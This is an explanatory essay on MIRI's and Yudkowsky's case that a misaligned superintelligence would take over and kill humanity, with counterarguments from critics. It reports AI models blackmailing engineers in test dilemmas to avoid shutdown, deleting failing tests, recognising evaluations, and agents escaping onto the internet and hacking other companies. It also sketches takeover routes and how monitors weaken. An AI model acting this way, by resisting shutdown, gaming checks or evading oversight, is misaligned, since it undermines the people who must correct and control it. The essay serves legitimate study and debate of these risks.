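# Yudkowsky and MIRI's case that takeover by a misaligned superintelligence is the central AI risk

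## What Yudkowsky and MIRI claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are AI researchers who argue that if anyone uses today's methods to build an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability, it will take control from humanity and kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and Soares is its president. In a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2023), described its work as the study of the technical problems in making smarter-than-human AI safe. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, technical research was the main focus until about 2022, and public warning has since taken its place. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* describes the aim of the warning as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems)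 worldwide. MIRI now publishes advocacy as well as analysis.

### The thesis and its terms

*The Problem*, MIRI's introductory essay of 2025, words the claim most carefully. It says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published the same year, is blunter. Its central sentence, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, says that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques, everyone will die. A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, was less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares and added "probably" to the title. MIRI's own stated odds also stop short of certainty, so the thesis, stated exactly, is that a superintelligence made with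 anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, whoever made it.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would have its own aims and would not be under anyone's control, so its builder could not use it against rivals, as the builders of most powerful technologies can. This matters a good deal for policy because it implies that the danger is the same whether the builder is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship, and that nobody can win a race to build one before a worse government does.

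Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, beats every human at chess but does not qualify because it can do nothing else. Yudkowsky's older writing more often uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defines the threshold by danger. He is concerned with any system able to defeat humanity, whatever it is called.

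An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that leave out human welfare. Alignment is the work of preventing this. An AI that does what a tyrant intends is not misaligned in this sense, even if it does great harm.

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares concerns direct takeover, in which AI systems deliberately seize control from humanity. Suppose a company lets an AI run its laboratories. The AI works faultlessly for six years, quietly gathers computers and factories that no person controls, and then locks its owners out. Yudkowsky and Soares put structural failures second. In a structural failure, competition, institutions and incentives produce the catastrophe without any AI plotting to take control. For example, firms and ministries might hand one decision after another to AI because those that hold back lose to those that do not, until people have neither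 wages nor any say in how they live. This is a case of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

A takeover is "direct" if the AI intends it, however long it takes. In MIRI's account, a superintelligent adversary would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively, which might take an afternoon or ten years. Showing that AI will improve slowly is therefore not enough to answer the thesis, although slow improvement would give people more chances to notice that something was wrong. The AI also need not intend to kill anyone. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass at a construction site, where the builders bear it no ill will but want the ground for something else. An AI that deliberately took over the planet's land and energy could make the Earth uninhabitable with its waste heat without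 ever regarding people as an enemy.

The thesis also does not depend on there being only one AI, since several misaligned superintelligences would be about as dangerous as one unless their rivalry happened to protect people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. MIRI expects a superintelligence to run many instances of itself, and to want humans out of the way partly because they might build a rival. Recent events have made the danger from many AIs easier to picture. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI broke loose in the spring and summer of 2026 and reached the internet. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and some hacked other companies.

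### The four texts

In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). That June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave his reasons for pessimism in 43 numbered points. He wrote it for people who already knew the field. They kept coming to him with different hopes about why humanity might survive, and each wanted a different one answered first. After several failed attempts at a well-organised case, he settled for what he called a list of individual rants.

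MIRI's website carries a later revision with a new opening for newcomers, which traces the danger to three things. The first is orthogonality, the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent AI won't necessarily be kind. The second is the technical difficulty of alignment. The third is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals all give reasons to seek resources, control and survival. The original 2022 version assumed that readers accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence, so anyone who doubts either will find it unpersuasive from the start.

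*The Problem* presents the argument to outsiders. Bensinger and colleagues (2025), a group of six that includes Yudkowsky and Soares, published it on MIRI's website in February 2025 and that August on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place. They wrote it independently of the book and wanted it to stand alone as a free introduction, since the book is long and costs money. They also meant it to tell governments what to do.

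MIRI's view of the danger has changed little since 2022, but its proposed response has changed. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky argued that an agreement among the big developers not to build AGI would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He thought somebody would have to align an AI well enough for it to perform a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a misaligned one. By 2025 MIRI was calling for the worldwide stop itself, with an effective ban, tight control over hardware, and an "off switch", meaning the infrastructure to shut down frontier projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, concludes that every course it examines, apart from building the off switch and halting, carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

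Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. It came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. MIRI's release-day notice (2025) included discussion questions and offered support for reading groups, and an extensive online supplement covers topics the book leaves out. Three months later, MIRI (2025) reported that members of the US Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

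The anniversary post of 16 September 2026 is much shorter, a nine-minute read in which Yudkowsky and colleagues recap the year, consider how the book has aged and ask what should come next. MIRI's updates page lists a newer statement by Aaron Scher, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, that still describes superintelligent AI as an extinction threat.

### What they do not claim, and how sure they are

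Yudkowsky thinks alignment is solvable in principle. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives the example of neural networks, most of which for decades used sigmoid functions, which are fragile and carry the training signal poorly through many layers. A far simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Alignment may have similarly simple solutions. Scientists can ordinarily make as many attempts as they need, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody will know these solutions at the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to defeat humanity, when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

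In both the original text and the revised version on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors at all. This low bar makes his thesis easier to refute than it looks. A critic only has to show that developers can give an AI some regard for human life that lasts once the AI is powerful, not that they can give it exactly the right values.

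They also decline to predict how or when a takeover would happen. MIRI said in 2025 that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. It says that the specifics of a takeover seem impossible to foresee, and that this is no comfort. It compares the situation to holding a lottery ticket, which will either win or lose, though that does not make the odds even. MIRI argues that most goals an AI might have are incompatible with human life, so most of the tickets lose. The analogy shows that ignorance does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, but it does not show that an AI's goals are chosen at random. Developers train AI systems towards particular behaviour, and if training favours the few goals compatible with human life, their scarcity matters much less. Much of the disagreement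 with MIRI is about whether training does this.

MIRI says that if it had to name a number, its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. That figure is a judgement, not the output of a model, and there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate a rate. It is also conditional, so someone who expects governments to act in time could accept it and still think humanity will probably survive.

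MIRI cites other people's estimates alongside its own. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that when advising governments he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10% and 90%. Hinton and Leike were answering slightly different questions, and their estimates aren't a representative sample of expert opinion, because MIRI chose them to show how widespread the alarm is. Both men consider the danger grave, but MIRI's leadership goes further and considers the outcome almost certain unless somebody intervenes.

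### The argument in four steps

The case for that confidence is a chain, and it needs every link. If four things must all be true for the conclusion to follow, and the conclusion is to be 90% likely, then each of them has to be about 97% likely given the ones before it. At 80% apiece the total drops to 41%. MIRI does not do this multiplication. It argues that many different paths lead to the same end, so that each step would hold under a wide range of assumptions about what the AI is like. The steps, as MIRI sets them out, are these:

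1. AI passes human ability. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add hardware to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and AI that does AI research speeds up its own successors. Go is a favourable example, since a program can play itself endlessly and always learns who won, but the evidence no longer comes only from games: Yudkowsky and colleagues point to the hacking ability of Mythos, a model from the company Anthropic, which by March 2026 matched that of a nation state.

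2. It pursues goals. MIRI means this as a description of behaviour, with no assumption about feelings or desires: the AI persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. Stockfish does so on the chessboard, where it drops any plan that an opponent blocks and never drops the aim of winning. Long projects in a world full of surprises call for the same persistence, and since customers want AI that can finish long projects, companies are working to build it.

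3. The goals are wrong. Developers do not write an AI's goals into it. They train a network until it behaves well, and MIRI argues that good behaviour from a weak system under observation reveals little about what the same system would do with real power.

4. It can win. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, which sets it against humanity. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prevail in that conflict for the reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century: it would have the better technology.

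## Why they expect the first superintelligence to have the wrong goals

To train a modern AI, developers set up a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers and choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far each output falls short of what they wanted. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the score. MIRI describes the resulting AI as "grown" rather than designed. It quotes Hinton, who compares what the engineers designed to the principle of evolution and says nobody really understands how the resulting networks do their jobs.

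A loss function measures only a network's outputs. Suppose one network helps users because it cares about them, and another helps because helping earns good scores. They behave alike in training, so gradient descent favors neither. In points 16 and 17 of "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky concludes that even a simple, exact loss function does not create a matching goal inside the network. Nobody has a general method for giving a network a particular goal, or for checking that it has that goal.

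Researchers distinguish inner alignment, getting a system to pursue the target its developers chose, from outer alignment, choosing a good target. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, since the choice of goal doesn't matter until developers can give a superintelligence the goal they choose. Yudkowsky thinks the targets are also faulty. Much training relies on people rating answers, and people make systematic mistakes. A network that predicts the ratings perfectly has learned those mistakes too. A powerful enough system could also earn high ratings by deceiving the raters or replacing them.

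He adds in point 19 that nobody knows how to make a system care about things in the world rather than the data it receives about them. Readers still dispute this. Earlier coding models sometimes deleted the tests that their programs failed, so the remaining tests passed but the program was still broken. One commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* says newer models do this less, and takes that as evidence that developers can push a model's preferences towards the real outcome. Another replies that nobody knows what those preferences are, and that frontier models still tend to pursue the appearance of success.

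### The evolution analogy

MIRI argues that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, and its main evidence is the human species. Natural selection selected our ancestors for a single quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they and their relatives passed on their genes. Yet hardly anyone wants fitness as such. People want sex and sweet, fatty food because those things went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. Once people could make junk food and contraceptives, they could satisfy these desires without getting the nutrition or having the children that used to come with them. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting things that accompanied helpfulness in training, and stop being helpful once it could get them more directly.

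Yudkowsky also thinks it matters when human behavior stopped tracking reproductive fitness. Farming began about 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year human takeoff, and even farming did not break the link. It broke near the end, when technology, culture and self-reflection all changed in one fast burst, so an observer watching for trouble during the first four-fifths of that period would have seen none.

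Unlike natural selection, training has people in charge of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, therefore prefers to compare training to animal breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks that if breeders selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the result would quite likely be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond present human ability.

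*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the 2025 book, disputes the facts of the analogy. It argues that most people still want children, and that many want their own rather than seeking a genetically superior father from a sperm bank. On this reading, humans still pursue evolution's target fairly well, even after the invention of the condom.

Yudkowsky expected people to object that gradient descent is unlike natural selection. He answers that they give great weight to cases in which no general intelligence emerged, and little to the only case in which one did. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says that both find minimally workable solutions first and then build on them. Still, evolution is a single case, and breeders have never had to handle an animal smarter than themselves, so neither comparison is strong evidence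 on its own. The point about children is more awkward for MIRI because Yudkowsky counts any survivors at all as success. People kept a fair part of what evolution selected for. An AI that kept a comparable part of its concern for people might leave some of them alive, unless it found a way to satisfy that concern that had little to do with actual people.

### Why abilities would outrun good intentions

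In points 21 and 22, Yudkowsky explains why he expects the problem to get worse as an AI improves. He sums up the argument as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Questions about the world have right answers, so training can correct a system that gets them wrong. If a network predicts that a bridge will carry ten tonnes and the bridge falls at six, the error raises the loss, and gradient descent corrects both the prediction and the reasoning behind it. Training doesn't correct a bad goal in this way as long as the system behaves well on every training case. Yudkowsky also argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why brains that evolved on Earth could work out how to land on the Moon. He sees no equally simple core of good goals for training to find.

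Christiano agrees that an AI will more robustly learn a good model of its environment than a habit of being nice. He also agrees that above some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would produce good behaviour in training, because an AI preserves its influence by getting a low loss. But he finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalization too sloppy to support several steps of inference in a row, and thinks that the questions are subtle and that researchers can investigate them in advance.

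The argument also requires that training not strongly favour some of the goals that fit the data over others, which is doubtful. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, the doubter points to the success of deep learning. An astronomical number of functions fit any set of training data, and nearly all of them do something crazy on new inputs. Trained networks mostly don't, because learning favours simple functions that generalize well. The same bias might favour a simple goal, such as following instructions. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models trained to follow instructions on narrow material, such as questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. Its explanation is that the networks had already learned the concept from the text they first trained on.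 So good behaviour can generalize to some extent, but this doesn't show that it would persist if what the AI could get away with changed. Yudkowsky sees most of the danger in that change.

### The first critical try

In point 3, Yudkowsky says that practically all the real lethality comes from not getting a second chance. He works out the consequences in points 10 to 15.

Developers can't teach an AI to be safe by running a lethal one, seeing whether it kills its operators and scoring it accordingly. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to conditions it has never operated in. They can't keep to weak systems either, because they need an AI strong enough to stop the next project from destroying the world, and that would involve actions too large and expensive to rehearse a million times.

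Yudkowsky argues that some problems appear only late. His example is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned and deceive its programmers. If we assume, for lack of better information, that this is the median problem in order of appearance, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear after such deception begins. A real opportunity for an AI to overpower its makers may come last of all, because the AI first seriously considers that option when it expects to succeed. Developers can create an imitation of that opportunity and train against the bad behaviour there, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce local patches that would break in a superintelligence. If abilities rise quickly, many safeguards may fail at the same time.

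Christiano agrees that there will be one critical try, but he denies that developers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of treating the first claim as if it implied the second. He says researchers already have toy models of alignment failure, and standards they cannot yet meet for understanding the inside of a network. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one drastic leap from low to high intelligence, since training can continue as intelligence gradually rises. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of what other problems it hid, and if they solve it, they can examine those problems. So in his view the hidden problems affect the odds less than the fraction "half" suggests.

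This is a serious objection, but it doesn't reassure Christiano. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but leaves the scientific problem much the same.

### Yudkowsky's dragon

The same disagreement came up in August 2025 in the LessWrong comments on MIRI's *The Problem*. Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the essay did not address the possibility of several years with roughly human-level AI, which people could study and put to work. Yudkowsky replied with a story about a city that raises a dragon.

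The citizens of a city gain plenty of experience with a harmless baby dragon. One day it is strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city, and what they learned from the baby has to work on the adult the first time. This is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. Having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, growing at slightly different rates, doesn't help either, because at some point the dragons together can destroy the city, and no earlier experiment tested them under that condition.

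Shlegeris accepted that the two situations differ and that nobody can remove all the risk. But a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and he argued that to show a safeguard will probably fail, one has to name the feature of the new situation that breaks it. For example, if the AIs are already working against their developers, their good behaviour while they are weak is little evidence of what they will do when they are strong. If they are not working against their developers, he sees much less reason to expect disaster when they become strong, and he aims to ensure that this is the case.

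He also distinguished the level of ability at which an AI starts to plot from the level at which its plot would succeed. If AIs start plotting well before they could succeed, researchers can catch weak plotters and test remedies on them. If they start well after that point, people will have help from AIs that are more capable than humans and aren't plotting. Yudkowsky's story is most frightening if the two levels are close together, and Shlegeris saw no strong argument that they are.

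Another participant in the thread may have given the best answer to the demand for a feature. We can learn about real cars from crash tests because the cars on the road are almost exact copies of the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test because no chamber on the ground reproduces space, and many fail. A superintelligence would be harder still, because it would know whether it had a real opportunity to take over. The commenter compared it to a satellite with one set of code for "test mode" and another for "launch mode", whose engineers can test only the first. Realistic fake opportunities would solve the problem, but the commenter doubted that anyone could build them.

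Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change when AI development moves from a stage where people survive their mistakes to one where they don't. Twelve of the changes have earlier versions that careful developers notice. The developers imagine six more in advance and deliberately reproduce them, but the last six take them by surprise. If a third of their solutions fail under those six changes, everyone dies.

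That conclusion assumes that every solution is needed. One commenter objected that developers should build in redundancy, so that two-thirds of the solutions would be plenty. If several monitors watch for hostile plans and any one can trigger a shutdown, a hostile AI has to get past them all. The table uses invented probabilities for 24 safeguards to illustrate how much the outcome depends on whether every safeguard has to work.

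| How the 24 safeguards work | Chance that each carries over | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and all 24 must hold | 0.95 | about 0.29 |
| Independent, and all 24 must hold | 0.99 | about 0.79 |
| They hold or fail together | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Independent, and any 16 are enough | 0.95 | above 0.9999 |

For a 90% chance under the first arrangement, each safeguard would have to hold with a probability of about 0.996. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* compares this to the trick, which Yudkowsky himself has criticised, of making something look unlikely by splitting it into many stages. Programs can paint pictures people enjoy, though the same method would "prove" that they never will, since they would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. They can do it because those problems are not independent, and a network that learns one of them has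 learned much of the others.

Correlation can also make safeguards less effective. If a single fact, such as whether the AI wants to deceive its makers, determines whether they all fail, then the last row is no longer reassuring, because 24 monitors that share a weakness protect people no better than one. A commenter under the dialogue sensibly suggests judging a team by its record. We have more reason to expect a team to prevent the next problem if it has regularly prevented earlier ones than if it has only fixed them after they occurred.

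Yudkowsky thought the record was already bad. He wrote that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code failed, and that no worldwide halt had followed. Shlegeris answered that this was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this kind of cheating years earlier. He said he would start to expect a new surprise at each level if every tenfold increase in effective computing power kept producing strange behaviour that nobody could have found in weaker models. Yudkowsky thought it was irrelevant what people could have found, because the problems they actually missed would still kill them. Shlegeris was arguing that careful developers could learn step by step, and he conceded that real companies would probably be far more reckless. His argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that alignment must fail than against the claim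 that it will fail in practice.

### Letting each AI align the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to avoid the leap. Developers would first train an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert a year. They would ask it to build a slightly more capable successor that people can also trust, and the successor would do the same. No system would have to align one vastly more capable than itself, and the labour available for oversight would grow along with the AIs' abilities. Ten thousand such researchers running at ten times human speed could do more work within months than the whole field has done to date. The post acknowledges that AIs might already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. It concludes that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are compatible with any probability of takeover between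 10% and 90%.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a similar question from philosopher William MacAskill, who asks whether people could align an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align a more capable one, and so on. The book's answer is that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too clever to trust before somebody had solved it. Readers of the optimistic post complained that its first step assumes what is in dispute. One recalled an early experiment in which human graders rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to look as if it held the ball, because the graders couldn't tell the difference. The same could happen with plans for alignment, which are far harder to grade. Aligning AIs in a chain makes each step smaller, but it also passes on any problems the first overseers missed.

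### What the experiments of 2026 found

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) directly tested how far alignment training carries over to situations unlike those it covered. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down, and the researchers wanted to remove this behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both originally trained before the dilemmas were published.

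They first tried the obvious remedy, showing Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing temptations very like those in the test. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of that material it fell to about 1%.

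Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, although they looked nothing like the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour stood at 19% when the researchers left out a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave. Training on documents about that account and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this material was even further from the test.

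These results give some support to both sides. Training on material close to the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits, much as MIRI would predict of methods that change behaviour without changing goals. But training on principles did carry over to situations very different from the training material, which counts against any claim that good conduct cannot generalise. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, and the models learned different values depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. So the same examples of good behaviour are compatible with different goals, as Yudkowsky says, but developers have at least one way to influence which goals a model adopts. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise such a document without adopting the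 values it describes.

All these experiments took place where mistakes are survivable, so none of them tests the leap to a setting where they are not. The results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. According to a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of misalignment because it had recognised them as tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that this model, one of only two that Anthropic released after training on imitations of the blackmail test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

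When a model recognises a test, a good score no longer shows that it would behave as well with nobody watching, though it might. The 2026 reassessment of "AGI Ruin" argues that developers need only get safely from each model to the next, as they have so far, and that methods for a model several generations old do not have to work on today's. One commenter replies that Anthropic's checks for hidden misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that the models are becoming more able to do so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar trend in the models it tests before release. A monitor is typically another AI that reads a system's actions and reasoning, and according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let it catch misbehaviour are weakening.

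## How a misaligned superintelligence would take over

MIRI argues that the motive for a takeover would come from the same persistence that makes AI useful for long projects. People who say ChatGPT doesn't seem to have goals often also say it is bad at long projects, and MIRI thinks the two are connected. MIRI cites o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which planned more than earlier models and was also more tenacious.

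Suppose an AI tenaciously pursues the goal of moving a ball up a hill. Someone standing in its path is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. If its developers switch it off, the ball stays at the bottom, and if they retrain it to want something else, the ball probably stays there too. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no instinct for survival. Money, machines and influence would also help it move the ball, as they would help with nearly any goal. This is the argument for instrumental convergence. MIRI illustrates it with the chess program Stockfish, which takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates its opponent.

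How strongly the argument applies depends on the AI's goal. An AI whose goal is to put one ball on one hill by Friday would gain very little from owning a continent, although it would still have some reason to keep people from interfering before then. If the goal is instead to put as many balls on as many hills as possible, more land is always useful. Developers could try to build only AIs that pursue small tasks and stop when they finish, but the demand is for AIs that complete large tasks.

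MIRI describes three routes from such a motive to extinction:

- **Resource extraction.** People need air, water, sunlight and food, and an AI could put the same matter and energy to other uses.
- **Competition for control.** An AI with an easy way to stop people from building a rival would probably take it.
- **Growth of infrastructure.** Even an AI too powerful to regard people as a threat might cover the planet with machinery and leave it uninhabitable. If a machine can build a copy of itself in a week, one machine becomes about a billion in thirty weeks.

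MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them. Some economists' reasoning suggests that trade would be better for the AI, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker, as when people turned surplus horses into glue after the invention of the car. If a person's work is worth one unit a day to the AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would yield a hundred units if used for computers, the AI gains far more by taking the land and energy than by trading. Ricardo's law shows only that trading is better than leaving the person alone. MIRI's answer assumes that the AI can take these resources easily. If people could resist strongly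 enough, trade might remain the better option, so the argument about the AI's motive depends partly on the argument about its ability to overpower people.

### Two centuries of thought in a week

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking. MIRI calls this a minimum because computers might be even faster and might think better. The figure of 10,000 is an assumption and doesn't follow from MIRI's comparison of transistors with neurons, because nobody knows how many switches a good scientific idea takes. But the argument would still hold with a much smaller number.

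Experiments are a bigger difficulty. A project might take human scientists ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow or materials to age. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people would finish the nine years of thinking in about eight hours, but it would still have to wait a year for the experiments. The project would therefore go only about ten times faster, and making the AI a million times faster than people would barely change that.

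MIRI accepts that faster thinking wouldn't speed up a whole project by the same factor, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't let its owner do the shopping a hundred times faster. But it argues that a fast thinker would reorganise the work to spend less time waiting for tests. Software developers at Google try several designs a day because each test takes little effort. Designers of space probes can't, so they plan carefully, run simulations and get by with few real tests. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours, every test would be slow, and it would have time to plan everything as carefully as a space probe. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments faster than anything on a human scale. If these methods cut the year of waiting in a ten-year project to a month, the whole project would take about a month.

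How much waiting an AI could avoid depends on the subject. Engineers can simulate a space probe's path because they know the laws of motion extremely well, though probes still sometimes fail. Nobody can yet simulate a human body or a national economy nearly as accurately, and thinking harder can only partly make up for missing data. An AI planning a takeover would face its own version of the first critical try, since it could not rehearse the actual takeover and people might shut it down if it failed.

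MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many plans at once and would need only one to work. Twenty independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But if each plan also has a 10% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one exposes it is also 88%. The outcome then depends on which happens first, and on whether anyone who discovers the AI can still stop it. MIRI thinks discovery might not be enough, because a cautious company that halts its own project doesn't stop a careless company from continuing.

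### Is the world like a chessboard?

MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, who calls the world a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. Anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. MIRI adds that the real world allows far more kinds of move than chess, so defenders could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still miss most of the possible ones.

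Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, disputes the comparison in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh accepts that AI could surpass the best people at nearly everything, but complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how humanity is killed. Kaveh thinks that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed. The main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels.

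Kaveh is right that chess leaves out most of what makes action in the world slow. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start with no ports or mines of its own. But a slow takeover could still succeed, because slowness protects people only if they notice the preparations while they can still act. An AI might not have to hide the mines and factories, because companies that trusted its advice might build them openly and at a profit.

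Yudkowsky has told two stories to make a takeover easier to imagine. In one, from "AGI Ruin", an AI with little more than an internet connection designs microscopic machines that can copy themselves, gets people to help make the first ones, and kills everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and intends it to show that an AI would not need a robot army or human industry to take over.

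*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The story is meant to show that an AI could get from a company's computers to control of the world by steps a reader can follow. Sable's developers set it a large collection of maths problems, it escapes their control, and eventually a pandemic spreads across the world. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, the pandemic in the book comes in several waves, so the takeover happens in stages. The same notes say that Sable has some abilities that the best models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

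Neither story is a forecast. MIRI expects a superintelligence to find something better, so showing that one of the stories would fail doesn't refute MIRI. For the same reason, the stories can give its argument only limited support. A reader who doubts that superior intelligence is enough to win will ask how the AI would do it, and each method on offer depends on technology that nobody has built. Christiano raised a different objection in 2022. He thinks that by the time an AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will already have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. If he is right, a superintelligence will have to defeat a world much better equipped than ours.

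### Would AI pause near human level?

Whether Christiano is right depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. MIRI expects little or no pause between the two. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without seeing a single human game. MIRI claims in its essay that AI usually becomes vastly better than any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards.

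Readers of the essay objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, writing essays, writing code and recognising whether a picture contains a dog. Chess programs had existed for about forty years when one beat the world champion in 1997. AI's progress at Go looks sudden only if "doing Go at all" means playing at a professional level. One defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbole and suggested a milder claim, that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a few years.

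A few years might matter a great deal, since people could use them to learn from roughly human-level AIs before anything far stronger existed. One critic estimated that a three-year window would make takeover about three times less likely, which would lower a 90% chance to 30%. That estimate is a judgement, like MIRI's own, but the drop from 90% to 30% shows how much of MIRI's confidence depends on takeoff speed.

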